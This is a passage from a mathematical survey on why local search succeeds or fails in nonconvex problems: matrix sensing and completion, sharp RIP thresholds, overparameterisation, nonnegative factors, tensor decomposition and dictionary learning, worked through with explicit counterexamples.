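(1 − δ)‖X‖² ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖²

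for every matrix X of rank at most k. Multiplying all the measurements by a common factor first is allowed. Sensing needs the property at rank 2r, because E is the difference between two matrices of rank at most r.

The algebra of the previous proof carries over with the new average in place of the squared norm. At a critical point the second derivative along Δ is the average of ⟨Aᵢ, ΔΔᵀ⟩² minus three times the average of ⟨Aᵢ, E⟩². By RIP this is at most

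(1 + δ)‖ΔΔᵀ‖² − 3(1 − δ)‖E‖² ≤ −(1 − 5δ)‖E‖²,

which is negative for every wrong answer if δ < 1/5. The first theorem of this kind came from Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro, in *Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery* (2016). They also needed δ < 1/5, but at rank 4r, which is a stronger requirement.

If the entries of the Aᵢ are independent standard Gaussian variables, a constant multiple of nr measurements is enough to give RIP with any fixed δ, with high probability. U has nr entries, so this is the best possible order. RIP covers all low-rank matrices at once, so the same set of measurements works for every M*. The phase-retrieval theorem of Sun, Qu and Wright does not guarantee this.

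Ge, Jin and Zheng also prove the quantitative bounds needed to limit the running time. Let σ be the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of M*, and let δ = 1/10. Wherever the gradient has norm at most ε, either U lies within 20ε/σ of a solution or some direction has curvature −0.2σ or lower. Perturbed gradient descent therefore finds a good approximation in polynomial time. The guarantee weakens as σ shrinks, because a saddle that leaves out only a component of M* with a very small eigenvalue is almost flat. The result also extends to noisy data. If each bᵢ contains independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, every second-order critical point gives a matrix within order s√(nr log m/m) of M*.

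A matrix that is not symmetric, such as a table of ratings, needs two factors, M = UVᵀ. A two-layer linear network also computes this product. The factors are now more ambiguous, because doubling U and halving V leaves the product unchanged, and U can grow without limit while V shrinks. Ge, Jin and Zheng therefore add the term ⅛‖UᵀU − VᵀV‖² to the loss. This term is zero when the factors are balanced, meaning UᵀU = VᵀV. Every M has a balanced factorisation, so the correct answer still has zero loss.

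The proof then stacks U on top of V to form a single matrix W. The product WWᵀ is symmetric and contains UVᵀ as an off-diagonal block. Measurements of UVᵀ give no direct information about the diagonal blocks UUᵀ and VVᵀ, which can be very large when the factors are unbalanced, so the added term controls them. The combined loss behaves like symmetric sensing with a RIP constant of 2δ, so the same argument requires δ < 1/10.

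### Why completion needs more assumptions

Matrix completion never satisfies RIP unless every entry is known. Let X be the matrix with a 1 in one unobserved position and 0 elsewhere. Its rank and norm are both one, but all its measurements are zero, so the lower bound would require δ = 1.

The same kind of matrix shows that some completion problems cannot be solved. Let e₁ be the vector with 1 in its first entry and 0 elsewhere, and let M* = e₁e₁ᵀ. If the entry (1, 1) is missing, every observed entry is zero. The matrix U = ce₁ then fits the data perfectly for every number c, although UUᵀ = M* only when c = 1 or c = −1. All of these points are global minima of the loss, so recovery fails even without spurious minima. The observed entries would be the same for M*, 5M* and the zero matrix. When only a small fraction of the entries is observed at random, the entry (1, 1) is almost certain to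 be missing.

Incoherence excludes such matrices. Let X be the n × r matrix whose columns are unit eigenvectors of M* for its nonzero eigenvalues. Then M* is μ-incoherent if every row of X has length at most √(μr/n). The squared row lengths add up to r, so their average is r/n, and the largest can be at most μ times the average. The smallest possible μ is n for e₁e₁ᵀ and 1 for the matrix whose entries are all 1/n. When μ is small, no single entry holds much of the information, and a random sample of entries is representative. For a nonsymmetric matrix, the condition applies separately to the left and right singular vectors.

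The sample must also include an entry from every row. If no entry in a row or its matching column is observed, the sample does not determine that row, however incoherent M* is. The theorems therefore assume that each entry is observed independently with probability p. A random sample will probably miss some row unless pn is at least about log n, so any method needs on the order of n log n entries even for rank one.

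### A proof that survives missing entries

Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, began with the fully observed rank-one problem, M* = zzᵀ with ‖z‖ = 1. The earlier worked example solved that problem using the fact that the critical points are multiples of eigenvectors. This argument does not extend to missing entries, because the critical points then satisfy a different equation with no such solution. They therefore looked for a proof that uses only sums over the entries of the matrix, which a random sample estimates well. Their proof has three steps.

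1. At a critical point x, the slope along x is zero, which gives (xᵀz)² = ‖x‖⁴.
2. If the curvature along z is not negative, then ‖x‖² + 2(xᵀz)² ≥ 1. Since (xᵀz)² ≤ ‖x‖², it follows that ‖x‖² ≥ 1/3.
3. The slope along z is also zero, which gives (xᵀz)(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. The first two steps rule out xᵀz = 0, so ‖x‖ = 1, and the first step then gives x = z or x = −z.

When entries are missing, each equation and inequality holds up to a small error, so the argument shows that x is close to z or −z. An earlier result on the shape of the loss near the solutions then shows that any such second-order critical point is exactly z or −z.

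The estimates are accurate only if x is incoherent too. Assuming that M* is incoherent does not ensure this, because descent could wander to a matrix U with a few very long rows, where the sampled loss is a poor guide to the true error. Ge, Lee and Ma therefore added a penalty

Q(U) = λ Σᵢ max(‖Uᵢ‖ − α, 0)⁴,

where Uᵢ is the i-th row of U. The threshold α is large enough that the rows of U* fall below it, so the penalty leaves the correct solutions with zero loss. They chose the fourth power because it makes the second derivatives of Q change smoothly, which the algorithmic theorems require.

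Ge, Jin and Zheng combine the same penalty with the alignment argument. First, they show that no critical point has a very long row. If the longest row of U is longer than 2α, the penalty pulls it inwards with a strength that grows as the cube of its length. The part of the squared error that comes from UUᵀ also pulls it inwards. Only the entries of M* can push it outwards, and incoherence keeps them too small to balance the inward pull, so U cannot be a critical point. Second, they show that when U has no long rows, the sampled squared norms of E and ΔΔᵀ are accurate enough to keep the curvature along Δ negative. Third, they show that the penalty adds too little curvature along Δ to cancel this negative curvature.

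Let κ be the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of M* to its smallest nonzero one. With high probability, the penalised loss has a benign landscape if

p ≥ Cμ³r⁴κ⁴ log n / n

for some constant C. The expected number of observed entries is pn², so for fixed μ, r and κ this is of order n log n, which matches the lower limit set by the need to reach every row. The dependence on rank is far from optimal. The theorem of Ge, Lee and Ma had terms growing as r⁶, and the fourth power is still much worse than the single power of r in the corresponding theorems for convex methods. Those methods need of order nr log² n entries when μ is fixed, but also memory of order n². The factorised loss needs memory of order nr for U, and each gradient takes time proportional to the number of observed entries for a fixed rank.

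Ge, Lee and Ma also show that in noisy matrix completion, even with Gaussian errors as large as the typical entry of the matrix, every local minimum is close to M* when p is large enough. The right values of α and λ are hard to choose in practice because they depend on μ and on the eigenvalues of M*, which are unknown in advance.

### The sharp RIP threshold

The condition δ < 1/5 comes from a chain of inequalities, so a better proof might have removed it. Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?*, asked whether any δ below 1 would do, and found that it would not. Their counterexample has only two unknowns. The true matrix is e₁e₁ᵀ, the measurements are

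A₁ = diag(√2, 1/√2), A₂ = √(3/2) × (0 1; 1 0), A₃ = diag(0, √(3/2)),

where the semicolon separates the two rows of the middle matrix, and the sum of the squared errors at x = (x₁, x₂) works out to

f(x) = 2(x₁² − 1)² + 8x₁²x₂² − 2x₂² + 2x₂⁴.

For a symmetric matrix X, the sum of the squared measurements lies between ‖X‖² and 3‖X‖². Dividing the sum by 2 gives bounds of ½‖X‖² and (3/2)‖X‖², so δ = ½. The three measurements determine the three free entries of a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, so solving three linear equations gives M*. Descent on f can still fail. At (0, 1/√2) the loss is 1.5, the gradient is zero and the Hessian is diag(0, 8), so this is a second-order critical point that is not a global minimum.

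Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues call this point a spurious local minimum, but it is a very flat saddle. The loss is 1.5 − 6x₁⁴ along the curve x₂² = ½ − 2x₁², which passes through the point, and has fallen only to 1.4994 at x₁ = 0.1. Making the two entries of A₂ slightly larger than √(3/2) produces a true local minimum, because the curvature in the flat direction becomes positive. This change raises δ only slightly above ½.

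The original point already hinders stochastic gradient descent in practice. The researchers ran this method, which uses one randomly chosen measurement at each step, from 100,000 random starts. After 1,000 steps, 12.1 per cent of the runs had failed to find the solution.

Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, proved that no counterexample exists with δ below ½ for matrices of rank one. They fixed a true matrix and a wrong answer x, and searched for the measurements with the smallest δ that make x a second-order critical point. The gradient and Hessian at x depend linearly on the matrix that contains all the products of measurement entries, so this search is a convex problem. That was unexpected, because checking RIP for a given set of measurements is NP-hard. Minimising over x and the true matrix then gave exactly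 ½. Zhang (2021), in *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime*, extended the result to every rank r. If the measurements satisfy RIP at rank 2r with δ < ½, the landscape is benign, and for every δ ≥ ½ there are measurements for which it is not.

A constant of ½ is still a severe restriction. The ratio of the largest to the smallest value of the average squared measurement, over low-rank matrices of norm one, must be less than three. This ratio is the restricted condition number, (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues note that fixed linear maps from real applications typically have condition numbers between 100 and 10,000, which corresponds to δ between about 0.98 and 0.9998. The theorem therefore suits random measurements, such as Gaussian ones, and covers few others. Convex recovery is also limited, since its guarantees hold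 up to δ = ½ and a known counterexample shows that they cannot extend beyond 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Above the threshold, spurious local minima are common, but descent often still finds the true matrix. For almost any nonzero vectors x and z, there are measurements with some δ < 1 for which x is a spurious local minimum and zzᵀ is the true matrix. Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues constructed one such problem with n = 12, r = 2 and δ of about 0.97, and stochastic gradient descent solved it from all 1,000 random starts. On another with n = 12, r = 1 and δ = ½, it failed in 59 of 1,000. The RIP constant therefore poorly predicts how often descent fails on a particular problem.

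A good starting point can make up for a large δ. For rank-one matrices and δ of at least 0.787, Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei proved that every second-order critical point with a loss below (1 − δ)² times the loss at the origin is a correct solution. A method that starts below that level and never increases the loss will therefore succeed. At δ = 0.9, the level is 1 per cent of the loss at the origin. A starting point computed from the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data can often meet this condition.

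### Searching at a higher rank

The other remedy is the one that McRae used for phase retrieval, giving U more columns than necessary. Let r* be the rank of M* and let r, the search rank, be the number of columns of U. Zhang proved that the landscape is benign if the measurements satisfy RIP at rank r + r* with

δ < 1/(1 + √(r*/r)).

This equals ½ when r = r* and approaches 1 as r grows.

| Search rank r | Largest allowed δ | Largest allowed condition number |
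|---|---|---|
| r* | 0.50 | 3 |
| 4r* | 0.67 | 5 |
| 9r* | 0.75 | 7 |
| 81r* | 0.90 | 19 |

These limits are exact for r* = 1, but for higher ranks there is a gap between this bound and the known counterexamples. In one experiment, Zhang ran stochastic gradient descent on a version of the counterexample at δ = ½ with n = 4. It failed in 11 of 100 trials with one column and succeeded in all 100 with two columns.

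*Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization* (2022) shows that the rule also holds for losses other than squared error. Suppose the loss is a twice-differentiable function of M, its curvature always lies between two positive numbers ℓ and L, and M* minimises it. If the search rank r is above ¼(L/ℓ − 1)²r*, local optimisation is guaranteed to reach M* from any starting point. With r = r*, such a guarantee is possible only when L/ℓ is below 3, which is the same limit as δ < ½.

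Increasing the search rank helps only modestly when the measurements are badly conditioned. A condition number of 100 would require a search rank about 2,450 times the true rank. RIP must also hold at the higher rank r + r*, so δ may increase as columns are added to U. McRae's argument for phase retrieval avoids this difficulty. Once r reaches n, every second-order critical point is a global minimum with no assumption on the measurements, but U then has as many entries as a full n × n matrix.

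### Nonnegative factors

Some applications, including clustering and image analysis, require every entry of U to be zero or positive. The usual algorithm, projected gradient descent, takes an ordinary gradient step and then sets any negative entries to zero. It often works about as well as gradient descent without the constraint. *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* (Zhang, 2026; first posted in May 2025) shows that the theorems above cannot explain this success.

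If M* has rank one and every entry is observed, the constrained problem has no spurious local minima. For any δ > 0, however small, there are measurements that create one. In the smallest case the true solution is (1, 0), and the loss is

½[(x₁² − 1)² + 2x₁²x₂² + x₂⁴] + α²(1 − x₁²)(2εx₁x₂ − x₂²),

where α and ε are small positive numbers of one's choice. The first part is the fully observed loss. The second is a distortion that corresponds to δ = α²√(1 + 2ε²).

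On the vertical axis, where x₁ = 0, the loss is ½(1 + x₂⁴) − α²x₂², which is lowest at x₂ = α. At (0, α) the slope in the x₁ direction is 2εα³, so moving right raises the loss. Moving left would lower it, but the constraint forbids negative x₁. The point (0, α) is therefore a strict local minimum, with a loss of ½(1 − α⁴) compared with zero at (1, 0). Without the constraint, descent would cross the axis and go on to the equally good solution (−1, 0).

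For small δ this minimum can be extremely shallow. With α = 0.1 and ε = 1, δ is about 0.017. As x₁ increases from the minimum, the loss rises by only about one millionth before it starts to fall at x₁ ≈ 0.001. The example proves that the landscape is not benign, but it gives little reason to expect projected descent to fail often when δ is this small.

These minima remain when columns are added, because Zhang's construction works for every true rank r* and every search rank from r* to n − r*. Without the constraint, a search rank above [δ/(1 − δ)]²r* is always enough to rule out spurious local minima.

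When M* has rank two or more, spurious minima can appear even if every entry is observed. For example, suppose there are g identical items and one different item, and M* has a 1 for each pair of items of the same kind and a 0 for every other pair. The correct U puts the two kinds in separate columns. Suppose instead that U gives each of the g identical items the row (1, …, 1)/√r and the last item a row of zeros. This U reproduces every entry of M* except the last item's diagonal entry, which it sets to 0 instead of 1.

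To correct the mistake, descent would have to give the last item a nonzero row v. A small v lowers the loss by about ‖v‖², because the item's own diagonal entry moves towards 1. It also makes the item look similar to the g others, which raises the loss by g(v₁ + … + vᵣ)²/r. The constraint keeps the entries of v nonnegative, so this increase is at least g‖v‖²/r, which exceeds the decrease when g > r. Without the constraint, the entries of v could sum to zero, and this increase would vanish. Zhang proved that for g > r the point is a spurious local minimum even when all the rows may change together.

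The minimum comes from the sign constraint together with the very unequal group sizes, not from any inherent difficulty in the problem, since the two groups are obvious from the matrix. Zhang suggests that clustering methods that work well in practice may do so because of additional conditions, such as a fixed total norm for U, which help prevent one large group from taking up every column.

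## Tensor decomposition

Matrix recovery determines U only up to a rotation, which is enough because only the product UUᵀ matters. Other problems require the individual columns, and a matrix may not contain enough information to find them. For example, Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ is the identity matrix for every set of orthonormal vectors a₁, …, a_d in d dimensions. A tensor has more indices and can contain enough information to identify the vectors.

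The order of a tensor is its number of indices, so a vector has order one and a matrix has order two. For a vector a, the rank-one tensor a⊗⁴ has the entry a_p a_q a_r a_s at position (p, q, r, s). Tensor decomposition starts from the entries of a sum such as

T = a₁⊗⁴ + a₂⊗⁴ + … + aₙ⊗⁴

and asks for the vectors aᵢ, called the components. (In this section d is the dimension and n is the number of components.) The order and signs of the components are lost, since −a and a give the same fourth-order tensor. The correct answers are otherwise isolated points, as Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, point out.

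Independent component analysis shows where such a tensor comes from. Suppose each observation is y = x₁a₁ + … + x_d a_d, where the aᵢ are orthogonal unit vectors and the xᵢ are independent random signs. The goal is to learn the aᵢ from observations of y alone. The covariance matrix of y is the identity, so it gives no information. The fourth moment does better, because for any vector u

E[(uᵀy)⁴] = 3‖u‖⁴ − 2 Σ (aᵢᵀu)⁴.

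The sum on the right is T with each entry multiplied by the matching product of entries of u, so averages of the data determine T. Similar constructions use data to recover the parameters of Gaussian mixtures and hidden Markov models, and the hidden vectors in dictionary learning.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Lazy Training for Over-parameterized Tensor Decomposition* that finding a decomposition with the fewest possible terms is NP-hard in general. Efficient methods therefore either assume something about the components, such as orthogonality or randomness, or use more terms than necessary.

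### Orthogonal components, one at a time

Let a₁, …, a_d be orthogonal unit vectors. One way to find a component is to maximise

f(u) = Σ (aᵢᵀu)⁴

over vectors u of length one. Write xᵢ = aᵢᵀu for the coordinates of u along the components, so that Σ xᵢ² = 1 and f = Σ xᵢ⁴. At a critical point on the sphere, the gradient of f must be parallel to u, which means that xᵢ³ = λxᵢ for every i and some number λ. Every nonzero coordinate therefore satisfies xᵢ² = λ. If s coordinates are nonzero, their squares add up to one, so each equals 1/s, and the value is f = s × 1/s² = 1/s.

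To classify these points, move from x along the sphere in the direction of a unit vector v orthogonal to x. The second derivative of f along this path is

12 Σ xᵢ²vᵢ² − 4 Σ xᵢ⁴.

The curvature along v is −4/s if v involves only coordinates where x is zero, and 12/s − 4/s = 8/s if v involves only the nonzero coordinates of x. A v of the second kind exists whenever s is at least two, and f curves upwards along it, so x is not a local maximum. When s = 1, every direction has curvature −4. The only local maxima are therefore the components and their negatives, where f takes its highest possible value of 1.

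In three dimensions there are 26 critical points. They lie in the directions of the face centres, edge midpoints and corners of a cube whose axes are the components.

| Nonzero coordinates | Example | Number of points | Value | Curvatures | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 1 | −4, −4 | global maximum |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 12 | 1/2 | 4, −2 | saddle |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 8 | 1/3 | 8/3, 8/3 | global minimum |

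In d dimensions, f has 3ᵈ − 1 critical points, of which 2d are maxima. With d = 10, that is 59,048 critical points and 20 maxima. At each of the remaining critical points, f has upward curvature of at least 8/d in some direction, so minimising −f is a benign problem and its saddles flatten only slowly as d grows.

Which component gradient ascent finds depends on where it starts. Under gradient flow each coordinate changes at the rate 4xᵢ(xᵢ² − f), so the largest one grows relative to the rest. The power method, which is gradient ascent with a particular step size, replaces each xᵢ by its cube and rescales. If the two largest coordinates start in the ratio 7 to 6, the ratio is about 1.6 after one step, 4 after two and 64 after three. To find the next component, one subtracts the first from T and starts again, but any error in the estimate of the first remains in the tensor.

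### All the components at once

In the work that introduced the strict-saddle condition, Ge and colleagues avoided this subtraction with an objective for d unit vectors u₁, …, u_d together. They minimise

Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ (aₖᵀuᵢ)²(aₖᵀuⱼ)²,

which can also be computed from T without knowing the components. It penalises any two vectors that overlap with the same component. The value is zero only if no component is shared, and with d vectors and d components each vector must then equal a different component, up to sign.

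For d = 2, let θ and φ be the angles of u₁ and u₂ from a₁. The objective becomes 1 + cos 2θ cos 2φ. It is 0 when the vectors lie along different components and 2 when they lie along the same one. When both angles are 45 degrees, the value is 1 and the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and −4, so this point is a strict saddle. Rotating the vectors in opposite directions lowers the value.

A short argument rules out spurious minima in any dimension. With the other vectors held fixed, the objective depends on uᵢ only through a term proportional to Σₖ wₖ(aₖᵀuᵢ)², where wₖ is the sum of (aₖᵀuⱼ)² over the other vectors. At a local minimum, uᵢ can have nonzero components only along the aₖ with the smallest wₖ. The d numbers wₖ add up to d − 1, so the smallest is below 1. If another vector lies entirely along aₖ, then wₖ is at least 1, so uᵢ has no component along that aₖ.

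Suppose that uᵢ uses two components at a local minimum. Both add the same amount to the objective per unit of squared weight, so uᵢ can shift slightly towards one of them without changing the objective. If some uⱼ shares that component, the shift increases the amount the component adds per unit of uⱼ's squared weight. The vector uⱼ must also use another component, which now adds less per unit than the shared one, so uⱼ can lower the objective by moving towards it. A local minimum therefore has no shared components, and its value is zero.

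Ge and colleagues also proved the version of the result that an algorithm needs, with margins that shrink only polynomially in d. Noisy gradient descent then finds all the components in a polynomial number of steps. Each gradient can come from fresh data, so the method never has to store the d⁴ entries of T, which number 100 million for d = 100. Orthogonal decomposition could already be solved by an algebraic method from 1970, which Wang and colleagues call Jennrich's algorithm and which works whenever the components are linearly independent. The theorem shows that descent on a nonconvex objective is also enough.

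### More components than dimensions

In many applications n is larger than d, which is called the overcomplete case. The components then cannot be orthogonal, and the coordinates xᵢ are no longer independent, so the calculation above fails. Ge and Ma studied the same function f(x) = Σ (aᵢᵀx)⁴ on the unit sphere when the aᵢ are independent standard Gaussian vectors. These vectors have length about √d, so the desired answers are the points ±aᵢ/√d.

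The objective averages 3n at a random point x, because each aᵢᵀx behaves like a standard Gaussian variable. At aᵢ/√d, the i-th term contributes about d², which is much larger than 3n as long as n is well below d². For example, with d = 1,000 and n = 30,000, the objective is near 90,000 at a random point and near 1,090,000 at aᵢ/√d.

Ge and Ma's theorem covers n between d^(1+ε) and d^(2−ε), for any small constant ε and large enough d. For any constant ζ between 0 and 1/3, with high probability, the set of points where f is at least 3(1 + ζ)n contains exactly 2n local maxima, each within about √(n/d³) of one of the points ±aᵢ/√d, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, ζ = 0.1 gives a threshold of 99,000, and the distance is about 0.005. The earlier result covered only small neighbourhoods of the components where the problem is effectively convex, whereas this set contains exponentially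 many saddles.

The proof treats two parts of the set separately. Near the components, a direct argument finds exactly one maximum for each sign of each component. For points that are not strongly correlated with any component, Ge and Ma used the Kac–Rice formula, which also appeared in the work on phase retrieval. At a fixed point x, let αᵢ = aᵢᵀx and let bᵢ be the part of aᵢ orthogonal to x. Up to a common factor, the gradient and Hessian along the sphere are

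Σ αᵢ³bᵢ and 3 Σ αᵢ²bᵢbᵢᵀ − (Σ αᵢ⁴)I.

The formula multiplies the probability density of a zero gradient at x by the average absolute value of the Hessian's determinant, counting only cases where no direction curves upwards. Integrating over the set gives the expected number of local maxima. The gradient and Hessian have the same joint distribution at every x, which reduces the integral to a single expectation, but no exact formula exists for the eigenvalues involved. An upper bound is enough, because the number of maxima is a whole number and is almost certainly zero if its expectation is far below one.

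The guarantee does not quite cover a random start. A sharper version of the theorem lowers the threshold to 3n plus a constant multiple of √(nd), but for large d a random start typically still falls below it, because the value of f there differs from 3n by only about 10√n. Ge and Ma conjectured that a constant number of gradient steps would be enough to cross the threshold, since the first step raises f by an amount of order √(nd). In practice, ascent from random starts finds components when n is much larger than d. In 2017, Ge and Ma called it a major open question whether spurious maxima exist outside the region the theorem covers.

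### The least-squares loss

The obvious way to decompose a tensor is to choose vectors w₁, …, wₘ and minimise the squared error of their sum. At order three this loss is

L = ‖w₁⊗³ + … + wₘ⊗³ − T‖².

Its perfect solutions are the same components as before, but it can have spurious minima even when those components are orthogonal. Take d = m = 3 and T = e₁⊗³ + e₂⊗³ + e₃⊗³, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the coordinate vectors, and consider

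w₁ = (0.958, −0.164, 0), w₂ = (−0.164, 0.958, 0), w₃ = (0.5, 0.5, 0).

The values 0.958 and 0.164 are rounded from (2^(1/6) ± 2^(−1/3))/2. With the exact values, the three vectors reproduce e₁⊗³ + e₂⊗³ perfectly but miss e₃⊗³ entirely, so the loss is 1.

To correct this, some vectors must acquire a nonzero third coordinate. Call the third coordinates c₁, c₂ and c₃. The error at position (3, 3, 3) falls from 1 to 1 − Σ cᵢ³, so for small cᵢ the reduction is cubic. The entries with exactly one index equal to 3 should be zero, but they now add 3‖Σ cᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ‖² to the loss. No two of the wᵢ are parallel, so the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ are linearly independent, and this term is at least a constant times Σ cᵢ². For small moves the quadratic increase exceeds the cubic decrease, so the point is a spurious local minimum. Adding more coordinate vectors to both the target and the solution gives an example in every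 dimension above three. The objective of Ge and colleagues has no such spurious minimum, because a component that no vector uses adds nothing to it.

The minimum belongs to a continuous set of triples of vectors in the same plane that all reproduce e₁⊗³ + e₂⊗³. One of these triples consists of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). At this triple, the change in loss from moving the zero vector has no quadratic term. Moving that vector to (0, 0, t) changes the loss to (1 − t³)², so the triple is an extremely flat saddle. At t = 0.1 the loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.998.

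Arjevani and Vinograd (2023), in *Symmetry & Critical Points for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition Problems*, proved that non-strict saddles occur in every dimension d for third-order orthonormal targets with m = d. Setting any number of the correct solution's vectors, but not all of them, to zero gives a saddle whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. The loss first falls at third order, so the theorems about escaping strict saddles do not apply. They also found strict saddles with few directions of descent. At one of them, d − 2 vectors are correct and the other two each equal half the sum of the two remaining components. The loss there is 3/2, and only two of the Hessian's d² eigenvalues are negative. Among the critical points they studied, those with higher loss generally had more directions of descent.

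Gradient descent does reach such points. In *Symmetry Breaking in Symmetric Tensor Decomposition*, Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2021) ran it from random starts on the third-order target with d = m = 12. In one displayed result, nine vectors are correct, and the other three lie in the plane of two components and miss the last, exactly as in the small example. The argument above shows that this is a true local minimum. In a second result, two of the vectors are parallel. The matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ are then linearly dependent, so moving both vectors can cancel the quadratic increase in the loss, and the point is a flat saddle even though the paper lists it as a minimum. Arjevani and colleagues checked only that the Hessian had no clearly negative eigenvalue, which cannot distinguish a true minimum from a flat saddle.

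Their evidence for other settings has the same limitation. They report spurious minima for the fifth-order target Σ eᵢ⊗⁵ with d = m = 12, and for a third-order target with d = m = 10 under a different norm, which averages the squared difference between Σ (wᵢᵀx)³ and Σ xᵢ³ over Gaussian x. The resulting loss is the population loss of a small neural network whose neurons cube their inputs. They left even orders for later work, although Ge and colleagues had already found in their experiments that the least-squares loss was unstable.

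### Extra vectors do not always help

In the example with three coordinate vectors, adding a fourth vector that starts at zero would create a path along which the loss decreases. Wang and colleagues proved that adding vectors does not always remove spurious local minima. For every order l ≥ 3 and every number of vectors m ≥ l + 2, they constructed a target that m vectors can reproduce exactly but whose least-squares loss has a spurious local minimum. In their model each rank-one term also has an adjustable coefficient.

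The simplest target of this kind at order three is (4/3)(v₁⊗³ + v₂⊗³ + v₃⊗³), where the vᵢ are unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another and v₁ = e₁. Its only nonzero entries are 1 at position (1, 1, 1) and −1 at the three positions with one index 1 and two indices 2. Let all m vectors equal e₁/m^(1/3). The sum of their cubes is e₁⊗³, which matches the first entry but leaves the other three at 0, for a loss of 3. If the vectors move slightly to (pᵢ, qᵢ), each of those three entries becomes Σ pᵢqᵢ². This sum cannot be negative while every pᵢ is positive, so small moves cannot bring the entries closer to −1. The point is therefore a local minimum for every m, although three vectors are enough to reach zero loss.

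For even orders, the targets in this construction require some negative coefficients, while all the coefficients at the spurious minimum are positive. The construction therefore leaves open whether the same failure can occur for sums of fourth powers with positive coefficients, like the tensor T at the start of this section.

The spurious minimum again belongs to a larger flat set. One can shrink one of the vectors to zero and lengthen another to compensate, without changing the sum. From zero, the free vector can then grow in a direction that lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues built an algorithm on this observation. It restarts the shortest vector from a small random value at regular intervals, adds a penalty on the lengths of the vectors, and rescales the rank-one terms so that the origin is no longer a very flat saddle. For a target of rank r and order l, it comes within ε of the target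 with high probability, using a number of vectors of order

r^(2.5l) log(d/ε)/ε⁵.

The new bound on the number of vectors depends on the dimension d only through a logarithm. In lazy training, where all the vectors stay close to their starting points, fitting even a single random component provably takes on the order of d^(l−1) vectors. The new bound is smaller only when d is very large. For r = 2, l = 3 and ε = 0.1, with all constant factors set to 1, it falls below d² only when d exceeds about 15,000.

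## Dictionary learning

Fourth moments are one way to find hidden vectors in data. Dictionary learning relies on a different property, sparsity. The data are p vectors in n dimensions, which form the columns of a matrix Y, and the model is

Y = AX.

The columns of A are unknown building blocks, which form the dictionary. Each column of X, called a code, lists how much of each block one data vector contains. Most entries of X are zero, so every data vector uses only a few blocks. The task is to find both A and X from Y alone. Around 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field found that sparse codes with a learned dictionary reproduce properties of cells in early vision. Engineers have since used such dictionaries to compress and denoise images.

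Reordering the columns of A and the rows of X in the same way leaves the product AX unchanged, and so does changing the sign of a column of A and the matching row of X. A and X can therefore be recovered at best up to order and sign (and scale, unless the columns have a fixed length). An orthogonal dictionary with n = 10 has about 3.7 billion equivalent solutions. As in phase retrieval, a loss that is convex in A cannot have only the correct answers as its minimizers, because both A and −A are correct.

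Simple nonconvex methods nevertheless seem to work. In *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*, Sun, Qu and Wright (2015) cut real images into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and learned an orthogonal dictionary for each image by alternately updating the codes and the dictionary. For each image, the final values of the sparsity measure from 100 random starts differed by less than 0.1%. This result prompted the search for a loss with a provably good landscape, though it does not prove that the runs found the global minimum.

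### Looking for sparse vectors

Sun and colleagues assumed that A is complete, meaning square and invertible, so the rows of Y span the same space as the rows of X. Every vector in that space has the form qᵀY for some q. Combinations of rows of X are less sparse than the rows themselves. If each row has 10 per cent nonzero entries in random positions, a combination of two has about 19 per cent. With at least on the order of n log n random codes, the rows of X are, with high probability, the sparsest vectors in the space, up to scale. One can therefore look for a q that makes qᵀY sparse, without knowing A or X.

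Counting nonzero entries gives a discontinuous loss, so a common substitute is the sum of absolute values. An earlier method from 2012 fixed the largest entry of qᵀY at 1 and solved a series of linear programs. It provably fails when the codes have slightly more than order √n nonzero entries each. Sun and colleagues instead fixed the length of q at one and minimised

f(q) = (1/p) Σₖ h(qᵀyₖ), with h(z) = μ log cosh(z/μ),

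where yₖ is the k-th column of Y. The function h is a smooth version of the absolute value. It is close to z²/(2μ) near zero and close to |z| − μ log 2 far from it, so a smaller μ gives a sharper approximation. Although h is convex, the requirement that q lie on the unit sphere makes the problem nonconvex.

### The landscape on the sphere

The theorem assumes Bernoulli–Gaussian codes, meaning that each entry of X is independently nonzero with probability θ and the nonzero entries are standard Gaussian. If A is also orthogonal, changing A only rotates the landscape, so one can take A to be the identity. The correct answers are then the 2n vectors ±e₁, …, ±eₙ, each of which picks out one row of X.

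A short calculation with the plain absolute value shows why these are the global minima of the population loss. For a random code x, let R be the length of the part of q that lies on the nonzero entries of x. Given the positions of those entries, qᵀx is Gaussian with standard deviation R, so the average of |qᵀx| is √(2/π) times the average of R. Since R lies between 0 and 1, it is at least R², whose average is θ. The loss is therefore at least θ√(2/π), with equality only if R is always 0 or 1, which for θ < 1 means that q has a single nonzero entry. At θ = 1, R is always 1 and the loss is the same everywhere, so the dictionary cannot be recovered from data with dense Gaussian codes.

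In two dimensions the whole landscape is visible. If q makes an angle t with e₁, the average of R is

θ² + θ(1 − θ)(|cos t| + |sin t|).

The loss has a V-shaped minimum at t = 0. It rises on both sides at a decreasing rate, reaches a maximum at 45 degrees, and then falls towards the next solution. Smoothing the absolute value rounds off the bottom of the V over a width of order μ.

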